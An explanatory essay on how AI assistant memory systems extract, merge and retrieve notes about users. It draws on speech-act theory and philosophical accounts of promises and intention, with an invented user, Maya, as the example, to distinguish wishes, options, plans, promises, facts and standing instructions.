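# How AI assistants with memory can tell a user's hopes from plans, promises and facts

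## How an assistant comes to remember what a user said

AI assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude run on large language models, programs that take in text and produce text in reply. The model keeps nothing from one conversation to the next. Apart from what it absorbed in training, it can use only what is in its context window, the stretch of text it can take in at one time, and a new conversation starts with that window almost empty. Memory is added software that writes down things about a user in one conversation and puts some of them back into the window in another, perhaps months later. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, launched its version in 2024. Google, Microsoft and Meta were all promoting theirs by the spring of 2025, according to *A Durable Synthesis of You* (Gaertner, 2026), an essay on how companies sell the feature.

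An assistant usually remembers what a user said by keeping notes. Each note, called a memory record, is a short text about the user that the assistant stores and can read in later conversations. It would be simpler to keep every conversation whole and have the model reread them all each time, but Chhikara, Khant and colleagues (2025) argue against this in *Mem0*. Months of conversation outgrow even the largest context windows, and most of the text is irrelevant to the question at hand. For example, a user might mention being vegetarian, spend hours on programming problems, then ask what to have for dinner. Their own system, which keeps short notes, also used over 90% fewer tokens (the word fragments in which models read text) than rereading everything.

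Users tell an assistant what they wish for, are wondering about, have decided or have promised somebody, as well as facts about their lives. An assistant that acts on a note weeks later needs some idea which of these the user meant, but the way assistants take notes does not guarantee that the note will include this.

### The path of a remark

Maya, an invented user, types "I'd love to run a marathon one day" while asking an assistant about a sore knee. She gets her answer about the knee and closes the app.

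The first step is extraction, in which software sends the exchange to a model with an instruction to pick out what is worth keeping. In the design that Chhikara and colleagues describe, the model receives Maya's message and the reply, the ten messages before them and a running summary of the conversation, and it returns a list of candidate facts. In *Thinking Ahead*, a study of how assistants find relevant memories, Chopra, Chintalapudi and colleagues (2026) instruct the model to return "short, atomic facts about the user", each one concise and self-contained. Maya doesn't have to ask for any of this. According to OpenAI's *Dreaming*, ChatGPT's first memory feature mostly relied on cues such as "remember I'm traveling to Singapore in July", but newer systems also pick up what users mention in passing.

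A self-contained record has to make sense to a model that never sees the conversation, so "I" becomes "the user" and "the 14th" becomes a full date. These changes are useful, but a one-line fact has no obvious place for the sore knee, the joking tone or the question Maya was answering. "I'd love to" and "one day" are also easy to drop because the sentence still reads well without them.

The saved note is a rewritten summary, not a transcript. Gaertner describes what goes into a memory log as "less what you said than what a system decided you meant." In *Rethinking How to Remember*, Sun, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested one such system and found that its extracted facts lost 14.5% more of the information needed for correct answers than the original dialogue did. In their example, the extracting model left out a single modifier, the word "trans". The study measured lost detail in general, not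 wishes or plans in particular, but the words that mark a remark as tentative are mostly modifiers too. The original words may well survive elsewhere. OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT* lists past chats among the sources that ChatGPT can draw on. But unless the software goes back to those chats, its later answer is based on the note.

The software then stores the record in a database, usually with a date and sometimes with a label for its type and a pointer to the conversation it came from. It also computes an embedding for the record, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings. Before changing the database, the system of Chhikara and colleagues uses these embeddings to find the ten existing records most like the new one. A model then chooses whether to add the new record, update an old one with it, delete an old one that it contradicts, or do nothing.

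The system also periodically runs consolidation, the step in which a model rewrites conversation into memory records or merges existing ones. Chopra and colleagues run it after every 50 new records. The software groups records that are similar in meaning and dated within seven days of each other, and a model writes one record to replace each group. The model works from the earlier records, so if extraction dropped the words "one day", consolidation will not restore them.

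Merging and deleting both require judging which records conflict, which is harder than it looks. The technology site Thurrott quotes an OpenAI FAQ of June 2026 on the weaknesses of ChatGPT's older memory, in which stored items could contradict each other. OpenAI's example is a user with one record reading "I'm training for a marathon" and another reading "I sprained my ankle". Both records can be true at once, since the first reports what she is working towards and the second reports what has happened to her. They conflict only as grounds for advice. If a model treated them as a contradiction and deleted the older record, it would erase a plan that the user may still have.

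Retrieval happens when Maya comes back. She asks a question, the software turns it into an embedding, and the records closest to it go into the context window. In the notation of Sun and colleagues, slightly simplified, the system selects

top-K sim(e, q),

that is, the K records e with the highest similarity to the question q, where K is a number the designer sets (they use up to 25). Similarity of this kind is largely a matter of subject. If Maya asks about running shoes, a record that she dreams of a marathon and a record that she has entered one are both about running, and both are likely to come up. If the difference between them is to affect the answer, it has to be in the text of the record.

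The model then reads the question together with the retrieved records and writes a reply. A remark can still become firmer at this stage. In a worked example from Chopra and colleagues, a simulated user wants to pre-order a video game. In one retrieved record, the user prefers to finish one main game at a time and not start another until the current one is "completed or consciously dropped". The model's reasoning leaves out the option of dropping the game and describes the user as "committed to finishing" it, and the model advises waiting. The advice may still be good, since money was tight too and the researchers' own outline of this user's history also uses the word "committed".

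Some assistants use records without the user asking anything. ChatGPT Pulse, announced in OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Pulse* (2025), goes through a user's memory and chat history each night and delivers updates the next day, such as next steps towards "a longer-term goal such as training for a triathlon". OpenAI warned that people might get tips for projects they had already finished. The news site Axios was sceptical, writing in *With new app, ChatGPT prompts you* (2025) that "nobody wants to be bugged by a bot". In December 2026 OpenAI extended its proactive assistants, called dots, to ChatGPT Plus subscribers worldwide. OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT* promises that they will "find ways to help before you ask". A misread record does more damage when the assistant starts the conversation. When Maya asks about running shoes, she has raised the subject herself, but an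 unprompted message about marathon training may be based on nothing except the record.

### Six things Maya said

During one November, Maya makes six remarks about herself in different conversations, mostly in passing. The right-hand column of the table shows what an assistant would remember if it stored all six in the same form.

| What Maya said | Kind of statement | Stored in one form |
|---|---|---|
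| "I'd love to run a marathon one day" | wish | The user will run a marathon. |
| "I'm thinking of leaving my job in the spring" | option under consideration | The user is leaving her job in the spring. |
| "I'm starting Spanish classes in January" | plan | The user will start Spanish classes in January. |
| "I told my sister I'd drive her to hospital on the 14th" | promise | The user will drive her sister to hospital on 14 November. |
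| "I'm allergic to penicillin" | self-reported fact | The user is allergic to penicillin. |
| "Remind me every Sunday to call my father" | standing instruction | The user will call her father every Sunday. |

The records about the Spanish classes and the penicillin are fine. The ones about the marathon and the job contain claims Maya never made. The hospital record has the right date and errand but leaves out that she promised someone she would do it. The last record is the oddest because it turns a request to the assistant into a prediction about Maya, and nothing in it would trigger a reminder.

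The records in the right-hand column lack a status, meaning what kind of statement each one rests on and how firmly the user made it. Sorting records by type doesn't necessarily add this. Chopra and colleagues use six types, and their "Goal" type covers "stated intentions, plans, or upcoming events". The Spanish classes and the hospital trip clearly belong there, but the marathon and the job could easily be put there too.

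The status of a remark matters because it determines what the assistant may do with it. A wish, or hope, is something the user would like to happen but has not decided to bring about. The assistant may use Maya's wish to run a marathon when she raises a related subject. If she asks for an autumn weekend away and likes the idea of Berlin, it could mention that the city holds a marathon in September. Drawing up a training schedule unasked, or asking how the running is going, would assume she has decided to run one.

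Leaving her job is an option Maya is considering but hasn't settled on. The assistant can help her weigh it, including the case for staying. It shouldn't draw up next year's budget without her salary unless she asks for one. It also needs to be careful about where it repeats the remark. *Claude's memory works everywhere, and you decide what's in it*, an announcement from Claude's maker, Anthropic, promotes Claude's ability to draft an update for the user's manager from what it already remembers. If the assistant has recorded that Maya is leaving in the spring, that should not appear in the draft.

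Maya has decided to take the Spanish classes. A plan, or intention, is an action the user has decided on. An assistant can take it into account, for example by pointing out that a new weekly meeting would clash with the class, or by suggesting a Spanish podcast when she wants something for the train. She can still drop the classes without owing anyone an explanation. By February the assistant will also need to check the record, because it doesn't show whether she went.

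The lift to hospital is different because someone else is counting on it. A promise is an undertaking to another person, who is then owed the act and can release the speaker from it. (Where the difference between plans and promises doesn't matter, "commitment" covers both.) If Maya asks the assistant to book her a dentist's appointment on the 14th, it should mention the hospital trip fairly firmly before booking anything. But the assistant doesn't represent her sister, so Maya decides what to do about the clash, with her sister if need be.

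The allergy is a self-reported fact, meaning something the user says is or was true of her. The assistant has only her word for it, but should act on it whenever medicines come up, without waiting for her to repeat it. Of the six records, this is the only one whose absence could injure her. It may well be absent, because Anthropic has Claude leave health topics out of memory unless the user switches them on. Anthropic gives a gluten allergy as an example of why someone might do so.

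A standing instruction is a request that the assistant do something from now on. This is the only remark in which Maya asks for unprompted messages, and she asks for exactly one a week. Unlike her other remarks, it requires a timer as well as a note, because retrieval by similarity brings up a record when Maya asks about something related, and she may not ask about anything on Sunday morning. The instruction stays in effect until she cancels it. She has not asked the assistant to check whether she made the call, much less to conclude that she neglects her father.

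An assistant can store a remark as either less firm or firmer than it was. If it filed the hospital trip as a wish, it might book a dentist appointment for the same time without mentioning the clash, and if it filed the allergy as a preference, it might treat penicillin as something Maya would rather avoid. Most of the problems discussed below come from storing remarks as firmer than they were, and they take three forms. The assistant nags, asking Maya every week about marathon training that she never decided to begin. It pressures her, reminding her when she leans towards staying in her job that she had said she was leaving, as though she were now obliged to go. It also builds a false user model, an overall picture of Maya drawn from its records, in which she is a marathon runner about to be out of work, and it bases later answers on that picture.

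## What a speaker does in wishing, promising and reporting

Maya could say four things about the same race: "I'd love to run the Berlin marathon", "I'm running the Berlin marathon", "I told my sister I'd run the Berlin marathon with her" and "I ran the Berlin marathon". In saying these, she expresses a wish, announces a plan, reports a promise and reports a fact, respectively. A search by similarity would treat all four much alike because their subject barely changes.

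Speech-act theory, the branch of philosophy that studies what people do by speaking, owes most to the Oxford philosopher J. L. Austin. His *How to Do Things with Words* (1962) argues against the assumption that a statement can only describe something, truly or falsely. Someone who says "I bet you sixpence it will rain tomorrow" is making a bet, not describing one. An assistant that records every remark as a description of the user makes the same mistake.

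### Words, force and effect

Austin distinguishes three acts a speaker can perform. The locutionary act is saying certain words with a certain meaning. The illocutionary act is what the speaker does in saying them, such as asking, warning or promising. The perlocutionary act is what she brings about by saying them, such as alarming or persuading someone. In one of Austin's examples, a man says "Shoot her!" His illocutionary act is urging the listener to shoot. If the listener gives in, the man has also performed the perlocutionary act of persuading him.

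When Maya types "Remind me every Sunday to call my father", her illocutionary act (what she does in typing it) is a request. The software may then set a weekly reminder or only save a mistaken note, but she made a request either way.

In *What is a Speech Act?*, the American philosopher John Searle (1965) makes a related distinction between a sentence's content and its force. "Will John leave the room?", "John will leave the room", "John, leave the room!" and "Would that John left the room" all have the same content, John's leaving the room, but the first has the force of a question, the second of a prediction, the third of an order and the fourth of a wish. In *A Taxonomy of Illocutionary Acts*, Searle writes this as F(p), where F is the force and p the content. When software stores Maya's six remarks in one form, it keeps the content of each roughly right but gives nearly all of them the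 force of a prediction.

### Searle's five classes

Searle sorts forces into five classes, mainly by the point of the act. Four of the five also have a sincerity condition, the state of mind the speaker expresses whether or not she has it. Most have a direction of fit, meaning that either the words are supposed to match the world or the world is supposed to come to match the words.

To explain direction of fit, he borrows a story from the British philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe. A man goes round a supermarket with a shopping list while a detective follows him and writes down everything he takes. They leave with identical lists. If the detective realises at home that the man bought pork chops instead of bacon, he can cross out "bacon" and write "pork chops". If the shopper bought the wrong meat, he can't fix that by editing his list, because the list was meant to guide what he bought.

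| Class | Point of the act | Direction of fit | Sincerity condition | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assertives | commit the speaker to something's being true | words to world | belief | "I'm allergic to penicillin" |
| Directives | try to get the hearer to do something | world to words | want | "Remind me every Sunday to call my father" |
| Commissives | commit the speaker to a future act | world to words | intention | "I'll drive you on the 14th" (Maya to her sister) |
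| Expressives | express a feeling about something taken to be the case | none | varies, e.g. gratitude or regret | "Thanks for the advice about my knee" |
| Declarations | make something so by saying it | both | none | "I resign" (Maya to her manager) |

(Searle's own word for assertives in this paper is "representatives".)

An assistant's memory record describes the user, so if it doesn't match her, the record needs correcting. Some records describe plans, which set out what the user intends to do and aren't made false if she doesn't do it. Suppose Maya says in November that she plans to start Spanish classes in January. The record "The user plans to start Spanish classes in January" correctly reports what she said, even if she never enrols. "The user will start Spanish classes in January" is close enough at the time, but it turns out to be false if she doesn't enrol, and it omits that this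 was a plan she might drop.

The remarks about the marathon, the job and the Spanish classes are hard to place in the table. Maya's wish to run a marathon expresses a state of mind, so it looks like an expressive. But in Searle's account, a speaker using an expressive takes its content to be true already. You can apologise for stepping on someone's toe only if you stepped on it, and Maya hasn't run the marathon yet. She isn't asking the assistant to do anything either. The remark probably fits best among the assertives, as a report of what she would like. "I'm thinking of leaving my job in the spring" belongs there too, as a report of what is on her mind.

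Austin and Searle disagree about plans. Austin put "intend" and "plan" on the same list as "promise". He wondered whether declarations of intention belonged there, but he thought that saying "I intend" generally commits the speaker. Searle took "intend" off the list, arguing that intending is never a speech act, although expressing an intention usually is. For an assistant, the disagreement matters less than it might seem, because even if Maya commits herself by announcing that she is starting Spanish, nobody can complain if she changes her mind.

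The five classes separate facts, requests and promises well, but they are much less good at separating wishes, options and plans, which can all be classed as reports about Maya's mind. The column of sincerity conditions helps more because it distinguishes wanting from intending, though it doesn't explain what makes a state of mind an intention.

How firmly a speaker says something is separate from what kind of remark it is. Searle points out that "I guess Bill stole the money" and "I solemnly swear that Bill stole the money" have the same point but differ in strength. He also warns against treating all forces as lying on one continuum. A memory system that scored remarks on a single scale, from vague wish to certain fact, would make this mistake. "I think I'm allergic to penicillin" is a weak assertion, while "I would absolutely love to run a marathon" is a strong wish, and making it stronger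 wouldn't make it a plan.

### What Maya owes her sister

Maya told the assistant, "I told my sister I'd drive her to hospital on the 14th." Maya was reporting an earlier conversation, and if she made a promise, she made it in that conversation. Suppose she said to her sister, "I'll drive you on the 14th." We can check this against Searle's nine conditions for a sincere promise.

The first condition is that the requirements for any serious conversation are met. Both sisters understand the language and know what they are doing, nobody is threatening Maya, and she isn't joking or acting in a play. The next two conditions are that Maya expresses something definite and that it concerns a future act of her own. She can't promise to have driven her sister last week. She also can't promise that their brother will drive, though she can promise to make sure he does.

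The next two conditions are preparatory. The sister would rather have the lift than not, and Maya believes this. It also isn't obvious to both of them that Maya would drive her anyway. The sincerity condition is that Maya intends to drive. The essential condition, which for Searle makes the act a promise, is that she intends her words to put her under an obligation to do it. The last two conditions are that Maya means her sister to recognise these intentions by understanding the words, and that speakers of the language use those words for this purpose.

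People also make promises they don't mean to keep, and these are still promises. To allow for them, Searle relaxes the sincerity condition so that the speaker only has to take responsibility for intending to do what they promise. If Maya promised her sister a lift but never meant to drive, she still owes her the lift.

The assistant can check few of these conditions from Maya's one-line report, but it can make a good guess about whether her sister wants the lift, which helps it tell a promise from a hope. "I told my sister I'd run a marathon one day" has the same grammar as the remark about the hospital, but nothing suggests that the sister wants or needs Maya to run, so Maya was probably just telling her about a dream. The essential condition is harder to judge, because Maya may have said "I'll drive you if I can get the morning off" and shortened it when she told the assistant.

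If Maya did promise her sister a lift, her sister has a say in whether Maya drives, whereas Maya could drop a plan just by changing her mind. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Promises* (2008), describes the person who receives a promise as having "a temporary authority or sovereignty" over the other's will in that one matter. The sister can insist on the lift or release Maya from the promise.

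Plans and promises therefore end in different ways, and an assistant needs to notice which has ended. If the sister says that a friend is taking her, Maya is released from her promise, even if she would still like to go. If Maya tells the assistant "I really can't face the hospital run", she may be giving up her plan, but she is still bound by her promise to her sister. An assistant that deleted the record at this point would be treating a promise as a plan. It would do better to keep the record and offer to help Maya write a message to her sister.

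### Has Maya promised the assistant anything?

Suppose Maya tells an AI assistant, "I'll go to the gym tomorrow." Whether she has made a promise depends partly on why promises are binding, and philosophers disagree about that.

T. M. Scanlon argues that promises bind because of the expectations they create. His principle, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives in full, is roughly this. Suppose Maya deliberately leads her sister to expect a lift, knowing that her sister wants to be assured of it. Maya is trying to give that assurance and has good reason to think she has succeeded, and both of them know all this. Maya must then drive her sister or get her consent not to, unless there is some special justification. Scanlon derives this from a more basic duty not to manipulate people unfairly, so on his view breaking a promise is much like deceiving someone.

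An assistant can predict that Maya will go to the gym and keep her evening free. But Scanlon's principle applies only when the listener wants assurance and the speaker knows this and is trying to give it. There is little reason to think that an assistant wants assurance about Maya's exercise. Even if it did, she was probably just mentioning her plans.

The other account treats promising as a normative power, an ability to create a duty simply by communicating that one is doing so. Joseph Raz argues that people have this power because it is valuable, since it lets them commit themselves to others and so cooperate. He adds that a promise gives the speaker a reason to act and a reason to disregard most of the considerations against acting. Being tired on the morning of the 14th is the sort of consideration that a promise would give Maya reason to disregard. In *A Simple Theory of Promising*,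 Owens (2006) looks at the value to the other party. He argues that people often want authority over what someone else does, and want it for its own sake. In his example of a lift home, the promise gives the passenger the right to require the driver to drive.

On this second account, Maya promises only if she intends to give the assistant a right to require her to go to the gym, and "I'll go to the gym tomorrow" doesn't express that intention. On Owens's version, the assistant would also need an interest in having that right. So her remark isn't a promise on either account. The accounts differ if she types "I promise you I'll go. Hold me to it." A defender of normative powers would have to grant that she has now tried to bind herself, and would ask whether an assistant can hold authority over her. On Scanlon's account, the new wording makes much less difference, as long as nobody at the other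 end wants the assurance.

Both accounts have well-known problems. Scanlon discusses a friend who has broken so many promises that nobody believes the next one. That promise raises no expectation, yet it still seems to bind him. Scanlon's account also risks being circular. Maya's sister expects the lift because Maya is obliged to give it, but on his view Maya is obliged only because her sister expects it. The problem with normative powers goes back to David Hume, who found it mysterious that a form of words could create an obligation. He compared this to transubstantiation, the Catholic doctrine that bread and wine become the body and blood of Christ.

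Promises to small children are a harder case for the view that Maya owes the assistant nothing. The philosopher Nick Leonard points out that small children may be unable to rely on a promise in the usual way, yet we still think we should keep our promises to them. So an assistant's failure to form the right expectations doesn't by itself show that Maya owes it nothing. But a broken promise can damage a small child's interests, and it is doubtful that an assistant has any interest in whether Maya goes to the gym. Someone who thinks it does would have to reconsider whether she owes it anything.

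It is more natural to say that Maya has made a promise to herself, with the assistant as a kind of witness. Thomas Hobbes thought that such promises bind nobody, since a person who can bind herself can also release herself. Connie Rosati, by contrast, treats them as the central case of promising. But even if the promise binds Maya, it gives the assistant no claim on her, so the assistant would be wrong to tell her later, "but you promised me". "Hold me to it" is a standing instruction, which she can cancel.

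### Remarks that are hard to place

"I want" is hard to interpret because it can introduce either a report or a request. "I want a shorter version of this email" literally reports what Maya wants, but she is also asking the assistant to write one, and she would be annoyed if it only made a note of it. Philosophers call this an indirect speech act, in which the speaker performs one act by performing another. A request is sincere only if the speaker wants the thing done (its "sincerity condition"), so telling a listener that you want something is an easy way to ask for it.

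Searle's account of directives offers a rough test for telling requests from wishes, because a directive always calls for a future act by the hearer. If Maya says she wants a shorter email, she is probably making a request, since the assistant can shorten it. "I want to run a marathon" is probably a wish, because the assistant can't run it for her, unless she says it halfway through a discussion of training schedules. "I want to learn Spanish" is somewhere in between. The assistant could reasonably offer a first lesson, but it shouldn't record that she has decided to become fluent.

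Reporting a promise is also different from making one. Austin contrasts "I bet", which makes a bet, with "I betted", which describes one. In another of his examples, an anxious parent says "he promises, don't you Willy?", but Willy must still say "I promise" himself. A report of a promise can be false or out of date, because Maya may have the wrong date or her sister may have found another lift since. The promise itself can be insincere or broken, but not false. Maya may also report a promise someone made to her, such as "my brother promised to pay me back by Friday". Her brother owes her the money, but a record that reads "promise: repayment by Friday" doesn't show who owes whom.

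Jokes and outbursts often use the firmest language. Austin classes joking as a use of language that is "not serious", and notes that people swear to relieve their feelings. After a bad meeting Maya might type "I swear I'm quitting tomorrow". This sounds much more definite than her earlier remark about leaving in the spring, but it is probably worse evidence of what she will do. People also say "promise" without making a promise. In Searle's examples, someone accused of theft says "I promise you I didn't", which is an emphatic denial, and a teacher promises a lazy student a failing grade, which is a warning or a threat.

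Finally, a speaker can do two things with one remark. If Maya mentions her penicillin allergy while asking about a sore throat, she states a fact and also warns the assistant what not to suggest. "Tell my sister I'll drive her on the 14th" is a request to the assistant, and once her sister reads the message and accepts, Maya has also made a promise. Austin conceded that one could find every aspect of his classification in every class. A memory system that allows only one label per remark will sometimes have to leave out one of the things Maya did.

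### What the wording leaves open

The main objection to using any of this to sort remarks is that nobody can tell the force of a remark from its form alone. Austin looked for a test in grammar or vocabulary and concluded that no single one would work, because people use the same sentence in different ways on different occasions. "I shall be there" can be a promise, a statement of intention or a forecast. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Speech Acts* gives the similar example of a deep bow, which might be a sign of respect, a response to indigestion or a search for a lost contact lens. Force is even harder to judge in a typed message, which has no tone of voice, and Austin thought punctuation and italics were "rather crude" substitutes.

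A more worrying version of the objection misreads what Austin called uptake. He says I can't warn you unless you hear me and take what I say in the right sense. On this version, the listener's understanding is part of the act, so perhaps an assistant that takes Maya's wish for a plan has some share in deciding what it was. But Austin says only that an act needs uptake to succeed, and he expressly denies that the act consists in producing that effect. If the software doesn't recognise Maya's request for a reminder, her request has failed, but it hasn't become a prediction about her Sundays. Similarly, a listener who takes a joke for a promise is mistaken. For the hospital trip, the uptake that counts is her sister's anyway.

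The taxonomy survives the objection because its five classes are classes of acts, not sentences. Searle criticized Austin for confusing verbs with the acts people use them to perform. An assistant can't tell from the classes alone which act Maya performed, but it can tell what to look for. If things turn out differently from what she said, was she mistaken, or did she fail to do something? Who has to act, and who could call it off? When the sentence alone doesn't settle these questions, the assistant can often answer them from the rest of the conversation. If it can't, it can ask the speaker "Is that a promise?", as Austin suggests for "I shall be there".

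## When a wish becomes an intention

Even if Maya wanted to run a marathon more than she wanted to learn Spanish, the marathon would still be a wish and the Spanish classes a plan. The most influential account of the difference is philosopher Michael Bratman's *Two Faces of Intention* (1984), which examines how an intention affects what a person goes on to think and do.

### What an intention does

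Bratman starts from the fact that people plan. They can't work everything out at the moment of acting, and they need to coordinate what they do on Tuesday with what they do on Wednesday and with what other people are doing. So they settle some questions in advance, and an intention is typically part of a larger plan.

A desire, by contrast, "settles nothing" (Alonso, 2024, *A Hybrid View of Commitment*). In Alonso's example, someone wants to see the latest Scorsese film tonight and knows the local cinema is showing it, but stays at home with a novel. There is nothing wrong with the desire. But if he had intended to see the film, and still intended to when the time came, he would normally at least have tried to go. A person can also settle a question without finding one option better than the rest. If the Tuesday and Thursday classes suit Maya equally well, she still has to pick one. Once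 she picks Tuesday, she intends to go on Tuesdays, even though she doesn't want to any more than on Thursdays.

Someone who has decided to do something tends not to reconsider unless something relevant changes, since she would get little done if she reopened every decision each day. *BDI Logics* (Meyer, Broersen and Herzig, 2015), a survey of formal theories of intention, gives the example of someone who has decided to drive to Amsterdam to give a talk and so no longer needs train timetables.

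An intention also leads a person to look for ways to carry it out. Maya has to find a school, pay the fee and keep her Tuesdays free. She doesn't need to have done any of this yet, because plans usually start out incomplete. In another example from Meyer and colleagues, someone decides in autumn to visit Paris in the spring and only later chooses a weekend, a train and a hotel. A remark without details can therefore still report a plan. It would be stranger if January were close and Maya hadn't thought about where the classes were.

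Finally, intentions need to be consistent with each other in a way that desires don't. Bratman can want to play basketball today and also want to finish his paper today, knowing that he can't do both, but it would be irrational for him to intend both. He requires a rational person's intentions to be strongly consistent, which means roughly that she could carry out all of them in a world where her beliefs are true. An assistant can use this distinction when two records seem to conflict. If Maya would love to run a marathon and would also love never to get up early again, the assistant doesn't need to resolve anything. If she plans to take Spanish on Tuesdays and has just joined a choir that meets on Tuesdays, she would probably like to know about the conflict.

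A person can think she ought to do something without intending to do it. A smoker, for example, can conclude that she ought to quit and still decide to carry on smoking. *Intention* (2009), in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, presents this as the usual objection to the American philosopher Donald Davidson's later view that an intention is an all-out judgement that an action is desirable. When Maya says "I really should get fit", she is giving her opinion of what would be good for her, and an assistant shouldn't record it as a plan.

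Some philosophers deny that intention is a separate state of mind. Sinhababu (2013), in *The Desire-Belief Account of Intention Explains Everything*, defends the older view that an intention is just a desire paired with a belief. But he accepts that his account has to explain the facts about intention that Bratman points to. An assistant can use those facts to sort a user's remarks whether Sinhababu or Bratman is right.

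### Deciding and predicting

People usually express an intention by saying "I'm going to", but they also make predictions that way. Elizabeth Anscombe's example was "I am going to fail this exam". A student who hasn't revised might say this as a prediction, while one who means to hand in a blank paper as a protest would be expressing an intention. For Marušić and Schwenkler, the attitude is an intention if it rests on practical reasoning (reasoning about what to do).

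Asking why can help show whether a student who says "I'm going to fail this exam" is predicting failure or intending it. A student who is predicting will give evidence, such as not having opened the textbook, while one who plans to fail in protest will give a reason for failing. Anscombe used a similar question to distinguish intentional actions in general. She allowed that the answer might be "for no particular reason", as when someone is doodling, so a person who can't give a reason may still be acting intentionally.

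"I'm going to end up leaving this job" is phrased like a plan, but Maya may be saying it with dread. If she goes on to describe how her manager treats her, she could be giving evidence for a forecast or reasons for a decision, and the assistant would have to ask which. Forecasts and decisions also go wrong in different ways, like the detective's list and the shopper's. If Maya intends to enrol in the Spanish classes but doesn't, even though she easily could, then in Anscombe's words "the mistake is not one of judgment but of performance".

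### When a goal may lapse

In 1990 two computer scientists, Philip Cohen and Hector Levesque, turned much of Bratman's account into logic. Their paper, *Intention is choice with commitment*, specifies how committed an agent is to a goal by stating when the agent can drop it. The central notion is a persistent goal. Creel (2005), in the thesis *Intention Is Commitment with Expectation*, sets out the definition, which in slightly different notation reads:

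```
P-GOAL(x, p) ≡ BELIEVES(x, ¬p)
             ∧ GOAL(x, LATER p)
             ∧ BEFORE( BELIEVES(x, p) ∨ BELIEVES(x, □¬p),
                       ¬GOAL(x, LATER p) )
```

Here x is the agent and p is what the agent wants to be true. The symbol ¬ means "not", ∧ means "and", ∨ means "or" and □ means "always". LATER p means that p is false now but will be true at some point. BEFORE means that if its second condition ever comes about, its first comes about earlier. In plain words, the agent wants p to be true later, believes that p is false now, and won't give up the goal before believing that p is true or that it never will be.

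Suppose that in November Maya believes she hasn't started Spanish classes and has the goal of starting. If she goes to a first class in January, she then believes she has started, and the goal ends because she has met it. If she finds in January that the course is full, she is still committed to the goal, because she could start in April. But if her goal were to start by the end of January, it would end on 1 February, when she would know she could no longer meet it. An assistant that leaves the date out of a record therefore changes when the plan ends.

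GOAL is also narrower than wanting. Meyer and colleagues describe it as a desire that the agent has already filtered through beliefs about what is feasible, so it excludes many wishes.

Rao and Georgeff (1991), in *Modeling Rational Agents within a BDI-Architecture*, describe an agent who keeps to this definition as "fanatically committed". Maya isn't a fanatic, and nor are most people. They drop plans that they have neither carried out nor found to be impossible, often because the reason for the plan has gone. Cohen and Levesque allow for this with a version in which the goal is relative to something else. If q is the agent's reason for having the goal, the last part of the definition becomes:

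```
BEFORE( BELIEVES(x, p) ∨ BELIEVES(x, □¬p) ∨ BELIEVES(x, ¬q),
        ¬GOAL(x, LATER p) )
```

The agent may now also drop the goal if it comes to believe that q is false. Meyer and colleagues illustrate this with a student who returns to the dormitory late at night without a key and plans to climb the wall. Another student then arrives and opens the door. The first student hasn't climbed the wall and still could, but no longer has a reason to.

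Say Maya is taking Spanish classes because her company is moving her team to Madrid in the summer. If the company cancels the move, her commitment to the classes lapses, but she doesn't have to quit. Under the formula, she only has to avoid dropping the goal too early, and by then she may have come to like the idea of speaking Spanish. An assistant that hears about the cancellation has a good reason to ask whether she still wants to take the classes, but not to delete the plan. If it never recorded why she wanted them, it won't connect the cancelled move to the classes.

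A reason can also make a plan harder to change. Alonso imagines a man doodling in a coffee shop for no reason. He will stop for almost anything, such as a friendly neighbour coming in. But if the neighbour is obnoxious and the man is doodling to avoid him, he will keep doodling even when his own spouse wants to leave.

In Cohen and Levesque's theory, an intention is a persistent goal that the agent is committed to achieving by acting. If Maya's sister enrolled her as a surprise, Maya would get what she wanted without carrying out her intention. The computer scientist Munindar Singh argued that the theory still gives action too small a role. Cohen and Levesque had proved that, under certain conditions, whatever an agent has as a persistent goal eventually comes true. Creel reports that Singh gave the example of having a persistent goal that Helmut Kohl, then the German chancellor, be on top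 of Mount Everest. The theorem implies that Kohl would eventually get there even if neither he nor Singh ever tried to make it happen.

An assistant could easily make the mistake in Singh's example with a user. If Maya says every year for ten years that she would like to run a marathon, she has a lasting wish, but software that counted the mentions might take it for a plan.

Creel, Menzel and Ioerger (2007) repair the theory by assuming that agents don't put things off forever. They also separate weak intentions from strong ones. An agent with a weak intention is committed to bringing something about, whether or not it has worked out how, while one with a strong intention also believes that the action now beginning will succeed. In November, Maya's intention to learn Spanish is weak in this sense, like most of the plans people mention in passing.

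Singh also objects that the theory doesn't let an agent intend to repeat something it has just done, because a persistent goal has to be something the agent believes is false now. Creel and colleagues reply that the agent wants a different outcome from each repetition, as when a lumberjack wants every stroke to cut deeper than the last. Maya's calls to her father are similar. By Sunday evening she has already called him, and she next intends to call him the following Sunday. An assistant can't tell from a record that reads only "intends to call her father" whether she has already made the intended call.

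According to Creel, Cohen and Levesque meant this logic as a specification for building artificial agents, not as a logic for reasoning about other minds, although their own abstract adds that the principles approximate a theory of human action. Applied to a person, it is probably best used as a source of questions. Researchers still work with the wider belief-desire-intention model, which explains what an agent does by these three states of mind. In *The Belief-Desire-Intention Ontology for modelling mental reality and agency*, Zuppiroli, Longo and colleagues (2025) built a formal vocabulary for the model and tried it out with language models. The vocabulary has to express which desire an intention fulfils and when a state of mind begins and ends. Both would be useful for an assistant to know about Maya's Spanish.

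### Between a wish and a plan

Many remarks fall somewhere between "I'd love to" and "I'm going to". The most familiar are about an option the person is still considering, as when Maya is weighing whether to leave her job. Others are easier to mistake for plans because the person has decided something, but not what a careless listener would assume.

A conditional intention such as "If I get the job in Leeds, I'll hand in my notice" is firmer than "I'm thinking of leaving", because Maya has decided what she will do if she gets the job. Bratman counts a conditional intention as realised if the condition doesn't come about, so if Maya doesn't get the job and stays where she is, she has done what she intended. An assistant that saved this intention without the "if" would wrongly record that she meant to leave and didn't.

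People can also aim at something without believing they will manage it. Bratman imagines playing a difficult video game in which he guides a missile towards a target. He doubts that he will hit it, but he is skilled and he tries, and if he succeeds he has hit it intentionally. He then imagines playing a second game with his other hand. The games are linked so that both shut down if he is about to hit both targets. There is a reward for hitting either, so it makes sense to try for each. If he intended to hit each target, his intentions would be inconsistent with his knowledge that he can't hit both, and he would be irrational. Since he isn't, Bratman concludes that he intends only to try for each one.

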